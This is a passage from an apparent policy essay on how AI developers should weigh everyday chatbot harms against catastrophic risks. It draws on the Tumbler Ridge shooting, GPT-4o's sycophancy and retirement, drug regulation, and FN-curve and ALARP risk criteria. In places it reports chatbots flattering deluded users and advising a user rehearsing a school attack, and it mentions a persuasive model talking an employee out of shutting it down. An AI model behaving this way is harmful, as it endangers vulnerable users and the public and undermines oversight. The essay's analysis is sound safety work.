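The people closest to a user may not see it either. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), republished from The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old British sign-maker who talked to xAI's chatbot Grok for hours at a time. He stopped sleeping and began to talk manically. His family encouraged him to spend time on his laptop because nothing else kept him still. In April 2025, the authorities detained him under the Mental Health Act, and hospital staff let him keep using his devices. Jim had a history of trauma and drug use, but not of psychosis. His doctors now think that his chatbot use led to a psychotic episode, but nobody made the connection for months. He learned that other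 people had similar stories from a news article he came across.

A company that relied on complaints would not have heard from Jim while he was ill. The Human Line, the support group he contacted afterwards, had collected 376 self-reported cases by April 2026. Nobody has verified what caused them, but people reported them to a volunteer group rather than through a developer's monitoring system.

### Retiring GPT-4o

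The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best example of monitoring that worked, because OpenAI undid it within days.

Withdrawing the model altogether was much harder. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said had cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends. Many users had become deeply attached to the old model, some of them romantically, and they protested so fiercely that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Adam Raine's parents filed their suit over his death the same month, and seven more families sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and some of its users held a funeral for it.

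Part of this delay is defensible. The April warnings concerned an update that OpenAI had already undone, not the version it brought back in August. No court had found that GPT-4o caused a death, and at least one user credited it with saving his life. But by August OpenAI had a less sycophantic replacement and had already decided to switch, then reversed that decision because of users' reaction.

A company can switch off a model on its own servers almost at once, but the decision gets harder as more people come to depend on the model. The most dependent users protest the loudest, and they may also suffer most when it disappears. Emotional reliance develops gradually, so it seems suited to monitoring, but it is harder to correct once it has formed. This is a good reason to test for it before release, when nobody is yet attached to the new model.

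Changing a model may also help future users more than current ones. According to Pulitzer Center, fewer people seemed to become attached to ChatGPT after OpenAI made it less flattering, and the most extreme effects seemed to ease, though they didn't disappear. These are impressions, because nobody has published a count.

### Tumbler Ridge

It is hard to say whether the risk of violence by a single user should stop a model's release or be left to monitoring. An attack is sudden and irreversible, but a developer testing a model can't know which future users will become violent.

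On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to Canadian authorities. She had already killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. Around two dozen other people were injured (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police. Managers decided that the chats didn't show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which was OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT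 logs*. The Next Web (2026) reports that the employees who wanted to report her thought the risk was imminent, so the disagreement was about how to apply the threshold.

OpenAI banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened another, which the company's system for detecting returning banned users missed. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public. The ban had therefore caused OpenAI to lose track of someone it already had reason to worry about, while she could still use ChatGPT.

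After the shooting, Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened regulation, according to DW. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that the company had made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the authorities (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026).

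O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. The change could help with old cases only if someone reviewed them again, and her letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned.

Victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI in April. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September, alleging that the company's public relations officials, led by Chris Lehane, overruled its safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and said that public relations played no role. No court has ruled on the allegation.

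Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right that it wasn't imminent. If so, the managers applied the rule correctly, but the rule was flawed because it excluded people who were dangerous but not yet about to act.

Police may also be able to combine warnings that look weak on their own. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, but OpenAI could see only what she told ChatGPT.

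### The cost of reporting more people

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was reporting only about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Its investigators argued for reporting many more. Its lawyers wanted to give users more privacy, and the company warned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family. This account comes from Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays The Wall Street Journal's interviews with people familiar with the matter.

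OpenAI's staff had real cases to argue over. The company had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but not a Texas teenager who uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of his school, then acted out a shooting with ChatGPT for hours. As far as the employees know, the teenager hasn't hurt anyone. His case shows that even alarming conversations don't reliably predict an attack. The decision not to report him may still have been wrong, since a police officer or a counsellor might well have wanted to see those chats.

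If the threshold for reporting users to police fell far, false alarms would soon outnumber real ones. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 10 million of them were planning an attack, that would be 90 people. A review process that caught all 90 but wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 other users would also report about 9,000 people who weren't planning anything, or about 100 for each real attacker.

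Some of those 9,000 people would be novelists, and others would be frightened by their own violent thoughts and looking for help. If people expect a chatbot to report them, those who most need to talk may stop confiding in it. A mistaken report is still far less bad than a missed massacre, so a sensible threshold would accept many false alarms for each real attacker. Deciding how many is the hard part, and OpenAI hasn't published a number.

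Companies have options between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes alerts to parents about a teenager in acute distress and a plan to let adults name a trusted contact. Telling a relative is less intrusive than sending an officer, but it depends on the relative being safe and able to help.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the previous quarter. That pace would mean about 800 a year, which is 27 to 53 times the earlier figure if both counts cover the same kind of case. It is still only about one referral per quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

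OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. However, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest or which countries they went to. A rise from 30 to 800 could mean that OpenAI is finding more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones.

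One of the two news reports that OpenAI linked to as support shows the difficulty. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The police held him for 54 days before he went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may have saved a child's life, but this isn't yet proven. The missing replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged him or whether he was answering its questions.

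OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures. It could easily include some, since its *Trust & transparency* page already gives a half-yearly count of its reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation, which was 126,597 for January to June 2026. For violence, the most useful figures would be the share of referrals that police considered credible and the number of attackers whose accounts OpenAI had seen but not reported.

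Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the law should require companies to report violent threats. That would take the decision about whether to report away from people with a commercial interest in it. But if the law punished only missed threats, companies would protect themselves by reporting almost everything, and the police would have to find the few serious cases among those reports.

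### What a tester could have caught

OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT itself on October 30, described in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A tester could check most of these changes before a launch.

| Change | Users affected | Can a tester check it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers got their weapons | Everyone | Yes |
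| No practical information on weapons and security systems that could aid violence | Users OpenAI believes are under 18 | Yes, if it estimates their age correctly |
| Ending a chat when the user seems fixated on violence | Everyone | Partly, with simulated users |
| Pausing an account after several such chats | Everyone | Partly, with simulated users |
| Telling parents when it pauses a teenager's account over violence (planned) | Families with linked accounts | Yes, with test accounts |

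The limits on answers about past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so they will also obstruct historians and journalists. They burden many people slightly, rather than a few people heavily as police referrals do, and they don't require OpenAI to guess who is dangerous.

The Texas case involved two failures. OpenAI had to judge whether the teenager would act, which it could do only by monitoring him. But ChatGPT had also advised him on where to enter the building and what to say when the police came, and any tester who wrote a similar role-play could have discovered that it would. A release review can therefore test how a model responds to someone rehearsing an attack, without being able to predict who that person will be.

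### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't see conversations with these copies, so it can't flag an account or call the police. It can't update the copies either, and users can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't rely on correcting problems later, so it has to do all its checks before publication. This applies to harms of every severity, from a flattering companion to help with a pathogen. If GPT-4o's weights had been public, the users who held a funeral for it when it was retired in February 2026 could have kept running it. And if Van Rootselaar had been running a model at home, no company would have reviewed her chats.

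Testing before release also has to cover what other people could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published its delayed open-weight model in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. A similar test for user harm would retrain the model as an adoring companion and measure how readily it encouraged users' delusions.

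Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so the decision needs care, but publishing may still be the right choice. Companies that run open models for customers can monitor their own services, and many users will move to a better model when one appears. Openness also has benefits for mental health. The British researchers who varied a chatbot's warmth were able to do so because they had access to the model's internal workings. People who rely on a model they run at home also don't have to worry that a company will change its personality overnight. A mild tendency to flatter might be acceptable in a model with published weights, but real help with a biological weapon would not be.

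### How drug regulators divide the work

Drug regulation also combines a check before release with monitoring afterward. A company tests a new drug in trials, a regulator decides whether it may go on sale, and doctors and patients then report suspected side effects. The regulator can restrict the drug or take it off the market.

Regulators need those later reports because drug trials, like the chatbot trials, are too small to reveal rare harms. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

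Drug trials record nausea and headaches as well as deaths, and monitoring after approval looks for whatever the trials were too small to find, including fatal reactions. The division depends mainly on what a test of practical size can detect, rather than on how severe the harm is. By that standard, developers should test for many harms to users before deciding whether to release a model. A few dozen test conversations would have shown how badly ChatGPT's default model of August 2025 handled difficult conversations about delusions. A slight rise in the suicide rate has to be left to monitoring, because no trial before release could detect it.

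Drug regulators also have experience with dependence. When stopping a drug suddenly would be dangerous, doctors often reduce the dose slowly. A developer could retire a model gradually too, with long notice and help for its heaviest users. GPT-4o's users got six more months after OpenAI first tried to retire the model, but only because the company backed down.

The comparison with drug monitoring fails for several reasons. A drug stays the same after approval, but OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone in a weekend, so a single approval of ChatGPT would soon be out of date. A drug also has a stated purpose and dose. Its side effects mostly fall on the patient, so drug monitoring offers little guidance about a user who sets out to hurt other people.

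Developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can search the conversations on their own servers for signs of harm instead of waiting for a doctor to report it. But a drug company must pass reports of serious suspected side effects to a regulator, which can look for patterns and act on them. In the United States, no regulator receives comparable reports about chatbots and mental health, so the developer usually decides whether the evidence justifies withdrawing a model, even though it would lose customers by doing so.

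## Can one scale of thresholds cover both ends of the range?

Measuring all harms on one scale with one limit would make it easier for a developer to decide which ones to check before release. But the developer would first have to decide how much worse it is for many people to die together than for the same number to die separately. That choice alone can determine whether a mass-casualty attack or a chatbot's effect on its users looks like the bigger problem, and no test can show which choice is right.

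### Limits on ability and limits on risk

Developers' capability thresholds describe what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that caps, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a certain amount of damage. Other dangerous industries use actual figures. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

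A model's capabilities are only one cause of risk. The danger from a model that is good at virology also depends on how many people want to make a weapon, whether they can access the model, and how well society could respond to an outbreak. Two models could therefore cross the same capability threshold and pose very different risks. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.

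They still recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, because tests of capability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how a capability could lead to the harm, and set the threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that level without stronger safeguards.

Developers mostly seem to skip the first step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that their thresholds still lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on stating the developer's risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. Older industries normally set their risk tolerance at the planning stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that new AI safety practices often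 don't match established risk management and may undermine it.

A published numerical threshold could also give a company a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of a biological attack, so that no single expert controls the overall estimate.

Despite these problems, only a risk threshold could cover both ends of the range, because a capability threshold can't cover a tendency such as agreeing with deluded users. A risk threshold can be set in deaths, which are the same unit whether they follow a biological attack or a conversation. Koessler and colleagues say common units would help a company divide its safety effort consistently between risks. One definition they offer would count harm to users as well as harm by malicious people, though they think the case for risk thresholds is especially strong where a single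 event could cause large-scale harm.

### Ten expected deaths or twelve

A hypothetical model creates two risks. All the inputs here are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, not estimates for any real model.

- There is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year.
- The model has 1.2 billion users, somewhat more than ChatGPT has now, and causes one extra death a year for every 100 million of them. The expected toll is 12 deaths a year.

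The harm to users is slightly worse in expected deaths. But many people would worry more about the attack, and safety engineers have a way to account for that concern when they set a limit.

A frequency-number criterion limits how often events that kill N or more people may occur. The formula is F(N) ≤ C/N^a, where F(N) is the expected number of such events per year, C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how quickly it tightens as the death toll rises. If N increases tenfold, the maximum allowed frequency becomes 10 times lower when a is 1 and 100 times lower when a is 2.

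Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed a limit that can be used to calculate C. Under its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For the threshold to match this limit, C must be 0.01 when a is 1, and 0.5 when a is 2.

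| | Attack | Deaths among users |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per event (N) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Assumed frequency | Once in 1,000 years | 12 times a year |
| Limit if a = 1 | Once in a million years | Once in 100 years |
| Excess over the limit if a = 1 | 1,000 times | 1,200 times |
| Limit if a = 2 | Once in 200 million years | Once in 2 years |
| Excess over the limit if a = 2 | 200,000 times | 24 times |

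Both risks exceed the limit at both exponents. With an exponent of 1, the harm to users is 1.2 times as far over the limit as the attack, but with 2, the attack is more than 8,000 times as far over as the harm to users. The two are equally far over at an exponent of about 1.02, so even a slight extra aversion to large disasters puts the attack first.

### Who chooses the exponent?

The exponent is a value judgement, and regulators have chosen differently. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, calls an exponent of 1 "risk neutral" and an exponent of 2 "risk averse". The Netherlands uses 2 for industrial sites. In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, drew a line with an exponent of 1 through the 50-death point. It reported that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and said inspectors should therefore be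 guided by expected deaths instead.

The Dutch line is also stricter overall, allowing a 50-death accident once in 2.5 million years, compared with once in 5,000 years in Britain. But a stricter C raises both risks, relative to the limit, by the same factor, so it can't change which one ranks higher.

Sudden losses can do more damage to a society than gradual ones, which is a reasonable argument for an exponent above 1. But an exponent of 2 treats one disaster that kills 10,000 people as being as far over the limit as 100 million separate deaths, which is hard to accept.

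Dutch engineers have proposed a milder form of aversion for national limits. They take the expected number of deaths per year and add three standard deviations, which measure how much the yearly toll varies. The attack then scores about 960, because its toll is almost always zero and occasionally 10,000. The deaths among users score about 22 if they occur independently. On this measure the attack is about 43 times as bad, not 8,000 times. If a developer said only that it was "risk averse", the public couldn't tell which of these measures it meant.

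### A limit made for one site

HSE based its 50-death figure on industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and a chatbot with users in almost every country is much less like those installations than a dam or a stadium is.

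One could scale the limit up by the number of users. If we also assume that a typical site had 30,000 neighbours, 1.2 billion users would be equivalent to 40,000 sites. Multiplying the limit by 40,000, with an exponent of 1, would allow 400 single deaths a year, so the 12 deaths among users would be well within it. But it would also allow a disaster that killed 10,000 people once every 25 years. Few people would accept that from one company, and the victims of an attack needn't be users. It therefore makes sense to scale a limit on user harm by the number of users, but not a limit on attacks.

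The statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander pointed out a more basic fault in 1997. The criterion depends only on the point where a system exceeds the limit most. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with two systems, each exactly at its limit. One kills 10 people about once in 10 years, and the other kills 100 about once in 100 years. If an assessor combines the systems and adds their limits, the combined system is at only 55% of the combined limit, although neither system has become safer.

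The same fault affects the imaginary model. With an exponent of 1, its worst excess is the factor of 1,200 for deaths among users, so eliminating the attack risk would hardly change the model's score. With an exponent of 2, preventing all 12 deaths among users would not change it at all. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise expected harm, which either improvement would reduce. That avoids the inconsistency, but gives no extra weight to a disaster unless someone adds it separately.

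### Fifty deaths at once or one at a time

Under HSE's criterion, an attack that kills 50 people is one 50-death event, while 50 separate suicides are 50 one-death events. If both happened every year, an exponent of 1 would put them equally far over the limit. An exponent of 2 would put the attack 50 times further over the limit than the suicides.

The single-incident rule in American law and in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework goes further and excludes the suicides, however many there are. Oddly, an attack that killed exactly 50 people wouldn't qualify by its death toll either, because California and OpenAI require more than 50 deaths, while HSE's limit covers 50 or more.

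Treating single events separately isn't arbitrary. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in many industries do so, but they usually also limit the risk to each individual. American laws on frontier models have adopted a version of the limit on single events but not the limit on individual risk.

A limit on individual risk might not help much in this example. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as very low, and one in 10,000 as the most that anyone should impose on the public. The imaginary chatbot's average user faces a risk of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the lower figure. The TU Delft chapter illustrates the problem with a car that has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a death through a technical fault. A buyer might accept that risk, but 10 million such cars would cause about 100 deaths a year.

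Vulnerable users can also face a much higher risk than the average user. Suppose that 0.15% of the imaginary model's users showed signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT in a given week. If all 12 deaths fell among those 1.8 million people, their risk would be about one in 150,000. That is below HSE's upper limit, but nearly seven times the level it regards as very low. A developer would therefore have to set its limit on individual risk for the most vulnerable users rather than the average user.

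### What tests can rule out

A limit is useful only if a developer can tell whether a model meets it. Test conversations can show that a dangerous reply is uncommon, but they are a poor way to show that it is extremely rare.

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

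Even a failure rate of one in a million may not be reassuring, because if 1.2 billion users each had one conversation a week, it would mean 1,200 failures a week. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 3 million tests without a failure wouldn't be enough to establish that.

Most of those failures wouldn't kill anyone. The assumed 12 deaths a year would be about one in every 5 billion conversations. Tests with simulated users can't measure a death rate, so ruling out a rate that low would take about 16 billion conversations with real people, without a death.

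Testers need far fewer tests if they concentrate on risky conversations. If dangerous failures happened only with users in crisis, and those users accounted for one conversation in 1,000, then 3,000 tests of such conversations without a failure would indicate a failure rate below one in 1,000 in a crisis, and therefore below one in a million overall. But this works only if the testers know where the failures happen and can imitate those conversations well.

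The tests also have to be independent. Transluce divided about 50,000 simulated conversations among 77 model versions, or about 650 each. If a version failed in none of them, that would be enough to put its failure rate below about one in 200. But Transluce used only 157 simulated users, so many of the conversations were probably alike, which would make even that bound too optimistic.

The formula is even less useful for misuse, because it holds only if real conversations resemble the tests. An attacker looks for a prompt that the testers missed and can try thousands of them. A safeguard that fails once in a million random prompts may fail every time against someone who has found a prompt that defeats it.

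A developer could sensibly set a limit of 1% on bad replies in difficult conversations and check it with a few hundred tests. It can't check a limit of one extra death per 100 million users or one attack in a million years that way. Any figure for those risks has to come from a chain of estimates.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Most people harmed by a chatbot don't die. Health economists compare fatal and non-fatal harm using health-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as a fraction. If each of the 12 users who died lost 50 healthy years, the total would be 600 years. Suppose the chatbot also made one user in 100,000, or 12,000 people, depressed for six months, and that depression took away 40% of the value of that time. Together they would lose 2,400 years, four times the loss from the deaths.

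The measure can also make trivial effects look overwhelming. If the chatbot made every user's year a thousandth worse, equivalent to losing about nine hours, the total loss would be 1.2 million years. Trials of the size done so far would probably miss such an effect. An equally small improvement would count just as much in the chatbot's favour. A developer would have to decide whether to count effects that nobody notices.

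The weights are also value judgements. Counting life years gives a child's death more weight than an old person's, while counting deaths gives them equal weight. HSE says there are no generally agreed values for comparisons like this one, or for how much worse it is to die of something people dread. There also seems to be no standard weight for dependence on a chatbot.

Benefits raise a similar problem. Electricity kills people every year but, as HSE points out, it saves many more. If the imaginary chatbot prevented 20 suicides a year while causing 12, it would save a net eight lives a year. That would be a strong argument against withdrawing it, but it would save different users from the ones it harmed. The developer would still have reason to look for a version that prevented the 20 without causing the 12.

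People also tend to accept larger risks when they choose them. The TU Delft chapter describes a proposal for the Netherlands that would tolerate a yearly risk of death of one in 100 for mountain climbers, but only one in a million for people who live near a factory. This is a reason to be stricter about biological attacks, because chatbot users choose to use the product and victims of an attack don't choose their risk. The reason is weaker when the user is having a psychotic episode, since they may not be able to judge the risk or stop using the chatbot.

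A developer must then decide what to compare the new model with. If the old model caused 12 deaths a year and its replacement would cause eight, the release saves four people a year compared with keeping the old model, but kills eight compared with having no model. The first comparison is right for deciding whether to switch models, but a company that used only that comparison could call any model safe if it caused fewer deaths than the last. Koessler and colleagues add that if the baseline includes the models rivals are expected to release, each company could act recklessly because it expects the others to. They also recommend measuring the increase in the number of deaths, not the percentage increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

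The biggest gap in the comparison is the probability of the attack. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the probability for a real model is one in 100 or one in 100,000 a year. Across that range, the expected toll runs from 100 deaths a year to 0.1, so the attack could matter far more or far less than the 12 deaths among users. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the problem, because if the two extremes were equally likely, the expected toll would be about 50 deaths a year, almost all of it from the higher estimate.

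How much this uncertainty matters depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1, which suits someone who cares only about expected deaths, a slightly higher or lower probability changes which risk comes first, so the two can't be ranked until much better estimates exist. With an exponent of 2, which suits someone strongly averse to disasters, the attack comes first unless its yearly probability is below about one in 8 million, so a rough estimate is enough to put catastrophic risk first.

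The estimate for users is at least as uncertain, because public evidence can't show whether ChatGPT causes more suicides than it prevents. A figure of 12 is far more precise than anything a developer could measure today.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law relies more on a duty to keep reducing risk than on a fixed limit. A company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In 1949, the Court of Appeal held that a company can refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. A measure can therefore cost more than its benefits are worth and still be compulsory. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

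HSE's withdrawn guidance reduces the duty to two questions a developer could ask about any harm: what more could we do, and why haven't we done it? In Common Sense Media's tests, for example, ChatGPT's teen version had almost stopped naming a crisis hotline in its replies about depression. Restoring the hotline would cost OpenAI very little. Even if nobody knew how many deaths this would prevent, the rule would require the company to restore the hotline or show that doing so had some serious disadvantage, such as driving teenagers away from the conversation.

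For more expensive measures, costs and benefits need to be compared numerically. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, and the guidance mentions a suggestion that costs could be up to 10 times the benefits before they became grossly disproportionate. A safeguard that halved the imaginary chatbot's 12 deaths a year among users would prevent six deaths, worth £9.9 million a year, so the developer should pay at least that much and perhaps as much as £99 million. Halving the chance of the attack would prevent five expected deaths a year, worth £8.25 million, and could justify paying up to £82.5 million with the same multiplier.

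Treated this way, the two harms justify similar spending. But the multiplier can give disasters extra weight again. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, quotes advice that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Choosing a multiplier of 10 for the attack and 2 for the deaths among users would be much like choosing an exponent, though less extreme.

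The duty also doesn't replace an upper limit. HSE treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and the lowest as needing little further action. The test of gross disproportion matters mainly for the risks in between. A developer that adopted only this test could release a very dangerous model because every further safeguard was too expensive.

Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the ALARP rule vague and think it can make companies too cautious and hold back innovation. The vagueness may be a bigger problem for AI than for chemical plants. In most British cases, HSE can compare a company's precautions with good practice that the industry and the regulator have agreed on. For a new technology, a company may have to argue from first principles, weighing each risk against the cost of reducing it. HSE can reject a British company's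 argument, and a court may have the final say, but an American AI developer that decided a safeguard was too expensive would usually need to persuade only its own leaders and board.

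## Should one safety review cover the full range of severity?

Even without an agreed scale for comparing harms, a developer needs someone to decide whether to release a model. It could ask one committee to judge every harm from a user's suicide to a pandemic, or it could review catastrophic risk separately. The better choice depends on how closely the harms are connected and how much a few people can examine before a launch.

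### What a combined review could notice

When a company releases a model, it releases the model's knowledge of virology, its hacking ability and its manner towards lonely users together. Zico Kolter, whose committee at OpenAI considers the whole range of harms, told O'Brien that chatbots' effects on people need to be addressed "from a safety standpoint", as bioweapons and cyberattacks do.

A release can make one harm less likely and another more likely. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. If the safeguards hadn't been ready, delaying the release would have lowered the risk of an attack but left users with the more sycophantic model. A reviewer responsible only for weapons would have had no reason to consider that effect on users.

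So someone should see both sets of results before the final decision. But the same people don't have to examine all the evidence, because a company's leaders could combine two separate reviews.

Some harms also share a cause. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that people's deepening relationships with AI pose a new challenge for keeping AI systems safe and under human control. A model that is good at winning people over could keep a lonely user talking, help a propagandist, or talk an employee out of switching it off.

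In experiments described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), Britain's AI Security Institute found that larger models were better at changing people's political views. Training a model specifically to persuade helped even more than making it larger. The same techniques tended to make its claims less accurate.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar effect from training models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks. A product team might regard such a change as a matter of tone, and a reviewer who looked only at capability scores would miss the increase in errors.

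User harm, manipulation and loss of control share causes, which is a good reason to examine them together. The case for including biological weapons in the same review is weaker, because a model's tendency to flatter people is almost no evidence of whether it can troubleshoot a virology experiment.

Everyday failures could also show whether a release gate works, because a company can discover them quickly. OpenAI learned within days that it had been wrong about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after discounting its expert testers' unease because other results looked good. A company may never learn whether its judgement about a pandemic was right, and if OpenAI made the same mistake with a biology test, it might go unnoticed until an attack.

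A good record on common harms is weak evidence of safety from rare ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Improving self-harm scores could likewise make a safety committee too confident in ChatGPT's safeguards against helping users build weapons.

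The last argument for a wide remit is that a safety body that ignored deaths in the news would struggle to persuade people to trust its judgement about dangers they can't see. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, whereas concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for what motivates people rather than for the gravest risk. A safety body that followed public concern too closely might earn trust by fixing visible problems while neglecting a worse one.

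### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, challenges the idea that catastrophic and everyday harms are separate subjects. Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover, usually imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Kasirzadeh proposes a second route, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

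In her main scenario, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption have left people distrustful and institutions weak. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and divisions from earlier disinformation turn into widespread unrest. Governments struggling with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The cyberattack is the final trigger, but the earlier harms make recovery impossible.

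Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness makes a global crisis more plausible, but the world recovered from the pandemic, so the example doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent.

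Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is a strength of her account because it resembles the real world, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations to look for early warnings. This reply is less convincing, because a release committee needs to know how much manipulation or dependence is too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to later work.

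A little evidence supports one of the steps by which small harms might build up. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. If people who supervise AI systems lost their skills in the same way, they might become worse at noticing when a system was going wrong. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included Kasirzadeh, call the idea that such effects could accumulate into wider damage "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect such accumulation.

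Kasirzadeh's account supports a wide view of risk, but it doesn't clearly support a single committee. She recommends centralised control for sudden catastrophes, with international monitoring of advanced AI, and a network of bodies for harms that accumulate. These bodies would watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. OpenAI's committee couldn't do this alone, because the harms would come from many companies' models and interact outside any one company.

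A developer also doesn't need to accept her hypothesis to take user harm seriously. If a chatbot caused 2,000 suicides a year, that would be reason enough to change it, even if society were in no danger of collapse.

### The case for a separate review

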